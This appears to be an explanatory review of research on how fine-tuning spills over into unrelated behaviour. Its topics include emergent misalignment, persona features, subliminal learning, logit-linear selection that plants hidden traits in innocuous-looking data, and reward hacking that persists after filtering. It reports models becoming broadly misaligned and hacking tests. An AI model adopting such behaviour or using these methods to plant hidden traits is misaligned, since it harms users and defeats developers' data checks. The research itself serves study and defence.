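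In these invented numbers, flattery adds 1.0 to an answer's overlap and confidence adds 0.2. Using the matched kept set removes 0.18 of the effect, which is the 18 points of extra flattery multiplied by 1.0. The remaining 0.12 is the 60-point rise in confidence, from 40% of the pool to 100% of the kept set, multiplied by 0.2. Each part is a shift in the data multiplied by an overlap in the model. If the model were a table with a separate entry for each prompt, every overlap with the unrelated question would be zero, and neither shift would affect its answer. Most real spillover therefore depends on both selection and shared parameters, and the two routes differ in which trait's overlap carries the change.

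### A two-parameter example

Suppose a model has only two parameters, s and t, which both start at zero. Its log-odds of answering confidently are s + t on factual questions, and its log-odds of flattering the user are s − 0.85 on opinion questions. Before training, it therefore answers factual questions confidently 50% of the time and flatters the user on about 30% of opinion questions. The developer then trains it on confident answers to factual questions, and none of these answers contains flattery.

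At the start, the gradient of a confident answer is 0.5 for each parameter. With a learning rate of 0.4, one step raises both s and t by 0.2. Confidence rises from 50% to 60%, and flattery rises from 30% to 34% because its log-odds include s. The gradient of a flattering answer is 0.7 for s and 0 for t, so its overlap with the gradient of a confident answer is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The overlap formula multiplies this by the learning rate and predicts a rise of 0.14 in the log-probability of flattery, close to the actual rise of about 0.136.

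If the log-odds of flattery were s − t − 0.85 instead, the increases in s and t would cancel and flattery would stay at 30%. If they were −s − 0.85, flattery would fall to 26%. The training data and the gain in confidence are the same in all three cases, so a developer who inspected only the data couldn't predict whether flattery would rise, fall or stay the same.

### A lower bound on spillover

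In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove that under certain conditions fine-tuning a model must change its behaviour elsewhere. They measure spillover as half the average squared change in the model's outputs on a chosen set of evaluation inputs.

The gradients of the training examples span a set of directions in parameter space called the fine-tuning tangent space. Moving the parameters one unit along a direction in this space gives an average squared change in the evaluation outputs, calculated to first order. The smallest such value over all these directions is γ², and γ is the tangent-space overlap with the evaluation inputs. If γ is above zero, every movement within the tangent space changes at least one evaluation output to first order.

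For a linear model, whose gradients never change, the bound takes four steps:

1. Let r be the list of changes that the new labels require on the training examples, and J the matrix whose rows are those examples' gradients. To fit the labels, the parameter change Δ must satisfy JΔ = r.
2. Every step of gradient descent is a weighted sum of the rows of J, so Δ lies in the tangent space.
3. If J can lengthen a vector by a factor of at most σ, then Δ must have a length of at least ‖r‖ / σ.
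4. A movement of that length within the tangent space changes the evaluation outputs by an average square of at least γ²‖Δ‖². The spillover is therefore at least ½ (γ‖r‖ / σ)².

We can check the bound on the two-parameter model by treating its log-odds as the outputs. The developer wants to raise the log-odds of confidence by 0.4, so r = 0.4. The training gradient is (1, 1), so σ = √2. The gradient for flattery is (1, 0), and a unit step along the training gradient changes the log-odds of flattery by 1/√2, so γ² = ½. The bound is therefore 0.02. The actual spillover is half the square of 0.2, which is also 0.02.

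This example also shows why keeping parameter changes small doesn't prevent spillover. Gradient descent produces the edit with the shortest possible update, which raises s and t by 0.2 each and has a length of about 0.28. Raising t alone by 0.4 would produce the same gain in confidence without any flattery, but that update has a length of 0.4. A penalty on parameter movement therefore favours the update that spills over. A penalty strong enough to reduce the spillover would also prevent part of the edit.

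For non-linear models, Awasthi and colleagues prove a bound of the same form, with a different constant, in the "lazy" regime, where the parameters move so little that the gradients stay almost the same. The proof has to control two errors, because the gradients turn slightly out of the original tangent space during training and the outputs don't respond quite linearly to the parameters. Both errors shrink faster than the spillover as the requested edit gets smaller. Lazy-training theory usually uses small parameter movement to show that training converges, but this proof uses it to show that the edit must also cause a change elsewhere.

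The researchers tested the idea on a linear model, a two-layer network and a model with one attention layer. Each model first learned from inputs of two kinds, A and B, and then received new labels for a few inputs of kind A. Each kind of input lay near its own six-dimensional subspace, and the researchers varied how many directions the two subspaces shared. With 32 fine-tuning examples, going from no shared directions to all six raised the average squared change on B from 0.0026 to 0.1555 in the linear model and from 0.0062 to 0.1493 in the attention model. In another test, spillover grew when they moved the B inputs further from the training examples. Penalising movement away from the original weights kept the weights much closer to their original values, but large overlap still produced large spillover.

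The bound covers squared loss, whereas language models train on the log-probability of tokens. It also weakens as the training set grows, because γ is a minimum over all directions in the tangent space and each new example can add a direction that barely affects the evaluation inputs. A fine-tune on 6,000 answers may therefore have a bound close to zero and still cause a lot of spillover. Awasthi and colleagues offer the bound as a plausible explanation for surprising results in language models, but say that confirming this would take a more detailed empirical study. The bound gives only the size of the change, so a developer can't use it to predict whether her model will flatter more or less.

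### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the most studied of those results. As Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began praising dictators and recommending crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and in 6% on a pre-registered set of 48. The broad misalignment largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course.

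No training answer praised a dictator, so selection is an unlikely explanation if B means praising dictators or recommending crimes. But if B means acting against the user's interests, giving insecure code to someone who didn't ask for it already counts as B. The security-course version keeps the code but has the user request it, which removes that element. Later studies often use bad medical or financial advice, which is more openly harmful, so their training data contain more of B under this broader definition. Emergent misalignment is therefore clearer evidence that a narrow lesson spreads to unrelated subjects than that it spreads to a wholly different trait.

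The overlap formula implies that the effect can be estimated before fine-tuning. Nadaf made such an estimate for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, by computing how the first training step would change the model's preference for misaligned over aligned answers on 75 groups of unrelated prompts. In 69% of the groups, the step on insecure code increased this preference more than the step on the security-course version did, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect that the two datasets had in common. A step on ordinary, harmless chat overlapped with the misaligned answers even more than a step on insecure code did (cosine similarity 0.0233 versus 0.0192).

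The size of the overlap therefore doesn't separate harmful training data from harmless data in general. The first-step measurements predicted which groups of prompts would shift most over 375 training steps, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80, but mainly because some prompts are easier to shift than others. In the finished models, a judge found 1.8% to 5.2% of answers misaligned after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the security-course version. The original finding was that insecure code caused more misalignment, so Nadaf's gradient result explains an ordering that didn't appear in his own models' answers.

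Comparisons between single training examples are more encouraging. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) scored each example by how similar its gradient was to the gradients of harmful answers from the fine-tuned model. On the AUC scale, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, the score separated insecure code from closely matched secure code at 0.604 in a Qwen model and 0.865 in a Mistral model.

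*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) added a retraining test. It used gradients to estimate each example's influence on misalignment, and models trained on high-influence examples became more misaligned than those trained on low-influence ones. The most and least influential examples were not the same for every model, as expected if overlaps depend on the model as well as the text. Answers' scores on a rubric for wrongness and assertiveness correlated with their influence, but filtering by these scores worked less well than filtering by influence. Two matched kept sets may therefore still differ in how strongly they push the model towards B.

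### Persona features

If advice about cars, insecure code and a question about dictators have overlapping gradients, they presumably share something inside the model. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, proposed that they share a character. During its initial training, a model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker, including malicious ones. Strengthening a malicious character makes bad advice about cars more probable, so training on such advice strengthens that character. This would also change how the model answers the question about dictators.

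Researchers at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on synthetic answers in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. The model became broadly misaligned only when the answers were incorrect. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model's average activations on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning. From the 1,000 features that stood out most in this comparison, they picked the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment when added to the activations.

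The strongest feature, called "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its change in activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. In models fine-tuned on mixed datasets, its activation rose noticeably when only 5% of the examples were bad, although those models still scored zero for misalignment.

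Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model for incorrect answers. A reward carries much less information than a full written answer, so they suggest that misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it. Selection could partly explain the result instead, because rewarding incorrectness would also select for malice if the model's incorrect answers already sounded malicious more often than its correct ones.

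In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues looked for such features in four open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice made 17% to 35% of the models' answers misaligned, depending on the model and subject. The researchers then added one feature at a time to models fine-tuned on good advice. In Gemma 3 27B, a feature that is active on attempts to unlock an "evil" mode produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% from fine-tuning on harmful advice. In Qwen2.5-7B, the most effective feature produced them only 16% of the time, less often than fine-tuning on harmful advice did.

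Only about 20% of the selected features caused misalignment, but random features caused much less. In three of the models, random features from the same list of most-changed features produced average misalignment rates of 0.06% to 0.20%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the selected ones. How much a feature had changed during fine-tuning did not predict how strongly it could cause misalignment.

Vetter and colleagues next tested whether ordinary human writing could have the same effect as the synthetic advice. They searched a million web documents for those that most activated the features and found many stories about villains, domination and manipulation. For three features, they paired 1,000 such documents with suitable prompts, cleaned up the text while keeping its content and tone, and fine-tuned the models on the result. The highest rate of misalignment was 4.6%, in a run where 32% of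 the answers were incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini instead wrote new prompts and responses based on the same documents, misalignment reached 10.4%, and just under 10% of answers were incoherent.

The subject matter contributed to this result, since synthetic pairs based on random documents produced only 4.0% in the same model at the same learning rate. But it wasn't sufficient by itself. The human-written documents also had prompts, so the synthetic pairs must have added either a response in the style of an assistant or some other property of model-written text. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches a character formed in earlier training to the assistant's role, and that synthetic data do this efficiently without teaching anything new. Their experiment can't rule out that the models instead picked up habits from the guide model, GPT-4o-mini. Wang and colleagues had also found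 that human-written data rarely caused broad misalignment, and only when the fine-tuned models had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

### Persona-model collapse

The persona account assumes that fine-tuning changes which character the model plays but leaves the characters intact. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (May 2026) propose that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to tell characters apart and play them consistently. The two changes can occur together.

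Researchers asked models from four families to play 100 characters, such as a tour guide in the Himalayas, and to answer a 30-item questionnaire about morality ten times as each. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the models chose the ends of the questionnaire's six-point scale far more often. In GPT-4o, the share of such answers rose from 19% to 73%, compared with 48% after fine-tuning on secure code. The models also gave less consistent answers to the same question in the same role. Their measured consistency fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code, but it also fell by 60% after training on secure code. Most of the loss is therefore drift that occurs with secure code too, and only the remainder could help to explain misalignment.

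In another of their comparisons, the original models gave low ratings to care and fairness when they played openly toxic characters. When given no role, most of the models trained on insecure code rated nearly everything highly, including care and fairness. A model that had simply switched to one of those toxic characters should have rated care and fairness low too.

Costa and Vicente recorded the activations of Qwen3-235B on 1,000 character descriptions and measured how many directions the activations varied in from one character to another. In the last layer, training on insecure code reduced this number by 10.5%, about 7 percentage points more than training on secure code did. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference was only half a percentage point. Shifting every character equally towards villainy would not change the number of directions, so training must have changed something else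 as well. But as Costa and Vicente acknowledge, a change of character need not shift everything equally. They also trained only one model per condition.

Both accounts attribute spillover to shared representations, but they predict different results from steering. Subtracting the direction for a malicious character should repair a model that has adopted that character, but if the model's characters have blurred together, subtracting one direction should leave much of the damage in place. Vetter and colleagues reduced misalignment to almost the original rate in several models by steering single features, which supports the account in which the model adopts a malicious character. But steering left incoherence as high as before, and they did not test whether the repaired models could still play different characters well.

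### Correlation, steering and blocking

Three kinds of evidence can support the claim that a shared direction carries spillover. The direction may correlate with the change in behaviour, adding it to the model's activations may reproduce the change, or blocking it during training may prevent the change. Each kind supports a stronger claim about what happens inside the model than the one before. None of them shows how the change reached the other behaviour without information about the training text, because blocking a direction could also stop a model from learning flattery that its training answers contain.

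Much of the evidence on emergent misalignment is correlational. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measured how far test prompts lay from the training prompts in the original model's activations, and found that this distance correlated with how harmful the answers became after fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the more the activations of training and test prompts overlapped before fine-tuning, the more similarly fine-tuning shifted them. In their tests, the original activations explained 22% to 52% of the variation in later alignment scores. These results fit the overlap formula, but prompts that lie close together may be similar in many ways, any of which could be the cause. The evidence for persona-model collapse is also correlational, since Costa and Vicente leave interventions to future work.

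A correlation between a feature and a behaviour can mislead even when the feature does affect behaviour, because the feature can become more active without the behaviour changing. For each of 23 features, Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on the raw web documents that most activated it, and that feature became more active in 21 cases. But the models they tested for misalignment did not become coherently misaligned.

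Steering shows that a direction can produce misalignment rather than only accompany it, but fine-tuning may have produced the misalignment in another way. A feature that yields 62% misalignment when a researcher adds a large amount of it could play a minor part in a model that reaches 35% through training. Subtracting a direction from the fine-tuned model is a closer test, but it isn't specific either, because an intervention that makes a model more careful in general can suppress misalignment without affecting its cause. In Gemma 2 9B, for example, Vetter and colleagues cut misalignment after medical training from 27.5% to 1.25% by strengthening a feature for polite uncertainty.

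Nadaf's experiments show how much the effects of adding and removing a representation can differ. Before any fine-tuning, he had the model process the same responses under instructions describing the speaker as reckless or careful, and used the differences in activations to find a four-dimensional "persona subspace". Adding it to the original model made up to 45% of answers misaligned, while a random direction of the same size had no effect. Removing it from an already misaligned model during generation eliminated only 36% of the misalignment.

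Blocking features during fine-tuning tests how the behaviour forms. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) chose 20 features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that could both cause and repair misalignment, then penalised any increase in them during fine-tuning on bad advice or vulnerable code. Across six subjects, this reduced emergent misalignment by 93%, while the model's success at the narrow task fell by only about 4%. Penalising random features, or features chosen only because fine-tuning had changed them most, reduced misalignment partially or not at all. Since the training examples stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the chosen features carried most of the spillover in those runs. Misalignment gradually returned when training continued for more epochs, so these features weren't the only possible carriers.

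A successful block also has to leave the model able to learn A. When Nadaf removed his persona subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning, broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace left it at 27.5%. But the model's success rate at giving the bad advice it was being trained to give also fell, from 90% to zero. Nadaf notes that the two rates are not independent, because both come from the same alignment scores. Even so, if the model hasn't learned A, nothing can spill over to B, so this result can't show that the subspace links the two.

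## Training data that pass a trait on without showing it

When the developer balances her kept answers for flattery, she relies on a judge to find the flattering ones. Even if the judge is right about every answer, a set of answers can push a model towards a trait that none of them shows. In that case B is absent from both the kept set and the pool, so the filter formula predicts no shift, even though the choice of answers changes the model.

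### Scoring ordinary answers against an instruction

In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) deliberately build such datasets with a method they call logit-linear selection. They start with a preference dataset, which pairs each prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer, and a system prompt, which is an instruction that precedes the conversation. With one system prompt, they tell the model that it loves owls and mentions them in everything it writes.

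A teacher model computes the probability of each answer with and without the system prompt. For a prompt p, a system prompt s, a preferred answer r⁺ and a rejected answer r⁻, the score is

w = [log Pr(r⁺ | s, p) − log Pr(r⁻ | s, p)] − [log Pr(r⁺ | p) − log Pr(r⁻ | p)]

Suppose the teacher assigns two answers to a budgeting question log-probabilities of −40 and −42 without the owl instruction, and −41 and −44 with it. The instruction widens the first answer's lead from 2 to 3, so w is 1, even though neither answer has to mention an owl.

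The researchers divide each score by the number of tokens in the two answers, drop the pairs with negative scores, and keep a chosen fraction of the highest-scoring of the rest. They then train a student model on these pairs, without the owl instruction, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

### How faint correlations add up

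The method rests on an assumption called log-linearity. It states that one can represent every system prompt by a vector ψ(s), and every prompt with its answer by a vector φ(p, r), so that

log Pr(r | s, p) ≈ ψ(s) · φ(p, r)

The approximation is useful only if the vectors have few dimensions compared with the number of possible texts. Shetty, Syla and Li (2026) put the number of dimensions at about 10,000 in their lecture notes *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, which share the paper's title. They also cite earlier work that found this structure in a range of trained language models but not in untrained networks.

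Writing ψ(∅) for the case without a system prompt, the score becomes a product of two differences:

w ≈ [ψ(s) − ψ(∅)] · [φ(p, r⁺) − φ(p, r⁻)]

The first difference is the direction in which the owl instruction moves the model. The second is the direction in which training on the pair moves the model, provided that fine-tuning changes ψ(∅) and leaves the φ vectors roughly unchanged. Selecting high-scoring pairs therefore keeps those that push the model in the same direction as the instruction.

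An invented example shows how small these pushes can be. Suppose each pair's vector has 10,000 dimensions, a length of 1 and a random direction. Its component along the owl direction is typically about 0.01 in size, and is negative for half of the pairs. The sum of 10,000 random pairs has a length of about 100 and an owl component of about 1, which can be positive or negative. If we instead choose 10,000 pairs with positive owl components, those components average 0.008 and add up to about 80, while the components in other directions still mostly cancel. The cosine between the sum and the owl direction rises from about 0.01 to 0.62, although no single pair has a cosine above a few hundredths.

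Real training pairs don't point in random directions. Aden-Ali and colleagues expect selection to work less well on SFT data than on preference pairs, which cover more directions, because SFT datasets are often less diverse and their examples also push the model towards some other behaviour they have in common.

The paper proves the argument as a theorem for a student that starts as the same model as the teacher. The theorem assumes that log-linearity holds throughout training, that the φ vectors stay fixed, and that their distribution meets some mild conditions. Under these assumptions, if a student comes close to minimising the DPO loss, the shift in its preferences must correlate with the shift the system prompt would cause. For ten animals and OLMo2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, the measured correlation was between 0.47 and 0.57.

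### Owls, Spanish and an evil ruler

For the animal experiments, the researchers removed every pair that mentioned the target animal and cut each answer to 32 tokens. They asked the trained students ten general questions, such as one about personal finance, 100 times each. When teacher and student were both OLMo2-7B-Instruct, in many cases the student mentioned the animal almost as frequently as the original model did when given the instruction. The original model almost never mentioned the animal without the instruction.

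A second set of experiments used instructions to answer only in a given language. Students trained on the selected pairs often answered English questions in that language, even though the researchers had removed all pairs in it. A third set used the persona of an evil ruler who wants to subordinate humanity. After training on selected answers of at most 20 tokens, three larger students gave evil replies at least about as often as the same models did when instructed to adopt the persona. That comparison uses each student's peak over several checkpoints, and the reported question puts the model in the role of a kingdom's ruler, so the result is weaker evidence of how the students would behave in ordinary use.

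In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated the owl experiment with four other preference datasets. The student acquired the trait in only some conditions. On one dataset, it barely acquired the trait when DPO only weakly penalized moving away from the original model, and acquired it more strongly as the penalty grew.

This effect requires both the selection of particular pairs and a model in which answers about budgeting are related to owls, so it doesn't fit neatly into either route. Owls are absent from both the kept pairs and the filtered pool, so a comparison that holds B content at the pool's level would attribute the whole effect to shared representations. But the prompts and answers all came from an existing dataset, and the owl instruction influenced only which pairs were kept.

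### Numbers from an owl-loving teacher

Cloud and colleagues reported the best-known case of hidden transfer, subliminal learning, in 2025. In the version that Feng and colleagues describe, a teacher model instructed to love owls continues short sequences of numbers. The researchers discard every reply that contains anything other than numbers in the requested format, then fine-tune a student model on the remaining sequences. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher but has no owl instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the owl.

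The teacher's numbers amount to a selection from the student's own, even though no filter for owls is applied. The teacher is the student's starting model plus an instruction s, so it answers a prompt p with a sequence r at the plain model's probability multiplied by Pr(r | s, p) / Pr(r | p). Sampling from the plain model and keeping each sequence with a chance proportional to this ratio would give the same training set. Averaged over the teacher's output, the logarithm of the ratio can't be negative. Shetty and colleagues therefore explain subliminal learning in the same way as logit-linear selection, as the result of many examples that each lean slightly towards the instruction.

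Part of the signal in the sequences can be detected statistically, even if readers cannot see it. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's replies. They then replaced every number in an unbiased model's replies with a random draw from those counts, which removed any dependence on the prompt or the neighbouring numbers. In three small Pythia models, students trained on these artificial sequences acquired 40% to 92% as much of the preference as students trained on the teacher's own sequences. In four OLMo models of about a billion parameters, the share was 5% to 36%. Earlier studies of larger, instruction-tuned models had shuffled the teacher's numbers across replies and lost most of the effect, so the signal seems to lie in number frequencies in some models and in sequences in others.

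The student model also affects which traits are passed on. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 traits in each of three categories, animals, cities and colours. Training a student on data from a teacher with one preference also raised related preferences, mostly within the same group of animals, region of cities or family of colours, and a related trait often gained more than the teacher's own. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* had reported a similar effect, in which models trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers often named the wolverine. Related preferences would not be expected to rise if the numbers encoded only a single word, so the pattern suggests that the numbers activate something broader that those preferences share.

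According to Feng and colleagues, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that a trait is transferred when the student learns a single direction in its activations that approximates the effect of the teacher's system prompt. Other researchers locate the signal in the few positions where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens. The two accounts are compatible because the first concerns the student model and the second concerns the text it learns from.

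### The dispute over LoRA

In June 2026, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argued that the effect depends entirely on low-rank adapters. In its experiments, student models trained on 10,000 number sequences with adapters of different ranks. Transfer was weak at very low ranks, peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and fell at higher ranks. It disappeared under full fine-tuning. If that were true in general, hidden transfer would mostly be a hazard for people who use adapters.

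Feng and colleagues reproduced this inverted U and traced it to the learning rate, which the earlier study had kept the same for every rank even though the lowest ranks need a much larger one. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily up to rank 256. After training on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

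The remaining gap depended on the amount of data. With 500,000 different sequences, every rank that Feng and colleagues tested acquired the preference strongly, and so did full fine-tuning. Repeating 10,000 sequences 40 times didn't have the same effect. The students memorised the sequences within a few passes, and the higher ranks never reached the level produced by two passes over 25,800 different sequences. Feng and colleagues suggest that a large or tightly constrained training problem favours simple solutions over memorising, and that the hidden preference is one such solution. Consistent with this, penalising the size of the update also increased transfer.

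Their figures favor the effect, because they report each setting at the learning rate that produced the most transfer, after excluding students that wrote incoherently. But other studies also found the effect under conditions where, on the LoRA account, it should not occur. Tang and colleagues saw transfer in a Pythia model under full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that training a vision-language model on 100,000 sequences per trait raised the log-probability of the target answer by an average of 3.87 at rank 8 and 3.42 at rank 256. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) also reports an inverted U, which tuning removes. The paper also found that at ranks 128 and 256, adapters in only the first half of the layers passed on more of the trait than adapters in every layer.

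Adapters are therefore not necessary, though they make the effect much easier to produce. The correction does not affect the June study's other main finding, that subliminal learning depends on context, because Feng and colleagues trained and tested under the same default system prompt. In the June study, students were trained at rank 8 under a system prompt that named ChatGPT. They mentioned wolves in 97.9% of replies under that prompt, but in 0.9% under the default prompt for Qwen, the model they were built on. An evaluation that changes the system prompt could therefore miss the trait.

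The dispute makes it less certain that adapters are the cautious choice for spillover experiments. An adapter may change a model's general behaviour less than full fine-tuning on the same data, but still pass on more of a hidden trait.

### Reward hacking after the hacks are gone

Animal preferences are easy to measure, but developers more often want to keep out a fault such as reward hacking. Filtering out the episodes in which the model hacked did not remove the misalignment that followed, according to *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), as cited in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026).

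That finding alone doesn't show what in the data transmitted the misalignment. If a model that had already learned to hack wrote the remaining episodes, they could pass on the trait without showing it, like the numbers from an owl-loving teacher. They could also contain milder signs of the same attitude, which a filter for completed hacks would miss.

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a smaller experiment by three LessWrong users (ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout), gives some direct evidence of milder signs. They used a form of context distillation, in which a model learns from answers written under an instruction that is left out of the training data. Although every answer in the training set had a correct outcome, training increased the model's tendency to hack, even on test problems drawn from the same distribution. One of the three checked many of the only 146 training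 samples by hand and found two or three hard-coded solutions that the LLM judge had missed.

The reasoning in the training set showed more signs of reward hacking than the answers did. In the discussion under *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, an author reported that 50% of the reasoning traces mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests and 20% noted that one of the test cases was wrong. A judge that scores outcomes finds no reward hacking in such a set, though one that scores reasoning might find many of the thoughts that lead to it. If these thoughts were more common in the training set than in the model's ordinary traces, at least part of the result is selection-mediated spillover that scoring outcomes couldn't detect.

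### Separating the teacher from the data

In SFT on a teacher's answers, the teacher both chooses the text and provides the training signal, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Askin and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University separated them by training students through three channels. An earlier version of their study, titled *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer*, emphasized the data more. The latest version attributes the transfer to both the data and the teacher.

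The first channel is SFT on the teacher's answers. The second, off-policy distillation, uses the same answers but trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. In the third, on-policy distillation, the student generates the answers, and the teacher supplies only the probability it would have given each token the student chose. Training then favours tokens to which the teacher gives a higher probability than the student does. This is a form of reinforcement learning whose reward compares the two models' probabilities, so it weights the student's own outputs much as logit-linear selection weights existing pairs.

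The researchers made teachers by fine-tuning aligned models on harmful answers in one narrow domain, such as medicine. The students started from the same aligned models and trained on unrelated, benign prompts. For the first two channels, an LLM judge removed teacher answers that looked misaligned or incoherent. The original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, and the teachers made from it did so 83.3% of the time. The students reached 57.6% after SFT, 67.2% after on-policy distillation and 71.5% after off-policy distillation.

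On-policy distillation also let researchers test directly whether visible misalignment in the training outputs was responsible. A student occasionally writes a misaligned answer by chance, and the teacher's scores would reinforce it. The researchers had a judge delete such answers before every update, which left 80% to 85% of the samples. This removed B from the outputs, which goes further than matching it to the pool. After three epochs, the students were still as misaligned as those trained without the filter, because the teacher's scores on the harmless answers pushed them in the same direction.

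How much misalignment the students acquired depended heavily on the text. When the researchers replaced the general prompts with mathematics problems, misalignment fell to 25.6% for SFT and 24.5% for on-policy distillation, even though each epoch had more than six times as many samples. For off-policy distillation, they also had the teacher supply probabilities for the mathematics dataset's reference solutions, which no misaligned model had written. Misalignment in the students still reached 21.8%, about three times the original model's rate. Inspecting the solutions would not reveal the cause, because it lay in the teacher's probabilities.

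To find out what determines where misalignment appears, the researchers crossed two teachers with two sources of answers. One teacher had learned to be misaligned in medical tutoring and the other in summarising sports texts. Each supervised a student on answers written either by itself or by the other model. The table gives the share of misaligned answers from students based on Qwen3-14B:

| Teacher | Writer of the answers | Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | Medical advice | Financial tutoring |
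|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | Medical tutoring | 65.2% | 25.8% | 74.8% | 45.2% |
| Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | 61.5% | 26.5% | 76.0% | 42.8% |
| Sports summaries | Medical tutoring | 5.0% | 19.5% | 20.8% | 5.8% |
| Sports summaries | Sports summaries | 8.5% | 24.5% | 22.2% | 10.5% |

The pattern of misalignment barely changes with a different writer but changes completely with a different teacher. Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines where misalignment appears, while the data determine how much of it is passed on.

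The conclusion holds for distillation, where the student receives the teacher's probabilities separately from the text. In rejection sampling, the model learns only from the kept answers, so a teacher or reward model can influence it only through the choice of answers. GRPO lies between the two because it gives every answer a numerical reward. A reward that slightly favours what a flattering model would write could increase flattery through answers that no judge would call flattering.

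### What transfer to an unrelated model shows

One way to investigate a hidden signal is to train an unrelated model on the same data. Cloud and colleagues' original results suggested that number sequences would not pass a trait to such a model. They found no transfer between models that started from different random parameters. Their theory covers a student that starts from the same parameters as the teacher. Under suitable conditions, learning from any of the teacher's outputs moves such a student towards the teacher.

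Tang and colleagues tested this more finely with families of small models whose training histories are known. Each student trained on a biased teacher's numbers, and they counted how many students gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did. The last column gives the median gain among those students only, in percentage points over the matched control:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
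|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo, in either direction | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row is well above chance, so the effect doesn't require a common starting model, though having one makes it far stronger. In Pythia, the largest gains between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language modeling ability, so ordinary fine-tuning may not produce them.

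Logit-linear selection also works less well when the teacher and student are different models. OLMo2-1B-Instruct mentioned the target animal in 29.9% of replies after training on pairs it had chosen itself, but in only 3.2% after training on pairs chosen by Qwen3-8B. The correlation with the instruction's effect also fell, to between 0.03 and 0.14. Some traits transferred more easily. For example, a Qwen student often learned to answer in a new language from pairs that an OLMo teacher had selected. But in the language experiments, students trained on another model's selections often produced repetitive text later in training.

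Transfer to an unrelated model is evidence that the signal doesn't depend on something specific to one network, such as its starting parameters. It doesn't show whether the cause lies in the data or in representations, because either could produce it.

The first explanation is that the data contain faint but meaningful traces that any competent reader could use. Phantom transfer, a variant of subliminal learning, seems to work this way. As Feng and colleagues describe it, a teacher model with a preference, such as favouring the United Kingdom, answers ordinary instructions. A judge model that is told which preference to look for removes answers with even subtle signs of it. Students from other model families still acquire the preference. Follow-up work found that the remaining answers keep slight traces of it, which LLM judges and people can often identify. On this explanation, the transfer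 is ordinary selection on traces that the judge wasn't sensitive enough to catch.

The second explanation is that different models develop similar representations because they learn from similar text. Logit-linear selection assumes this by treating the φ vectors as roughly the same in every model. If the representations are similar enough, a set of answers could push many models towards a preference for owls without containing anything a reader would connect with owls. Aden-Ali and colleagues suggest that random numbers transfer traits between models so poorly because models agree less about how numbers relate to other things than about how meaningful sentences do.

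Comparing what readers find in the data with what students learn from it would help to tell these explanations apart. If a more careful judge can find traces of the trait, and deleting the answers that contain them stops the transfer, those traces are enough to explain it. If no judge finds any, and transfer weakens as the student's representations differ more from the teacher's, shared representations become a more likely explanation.

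A failure to transfer is harder to interpret. Tang and colleagues paired teachers and students from different training checkpoints of the same Pythia model. Apart from a correction for how close the two checkpoints were, the strength of transfer was nearly the product of a number for the teacher and a number for the student, which accounted for 95% to 98% of the variation. This product has the same form as the overlap formula for a single training step. Some checkpoints were good teachers but poor students. If an unrelated model learns nothing from a dataset, it may therefore just be a poor student, and the same data could still affect another model.

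### What a balanced set can still contain

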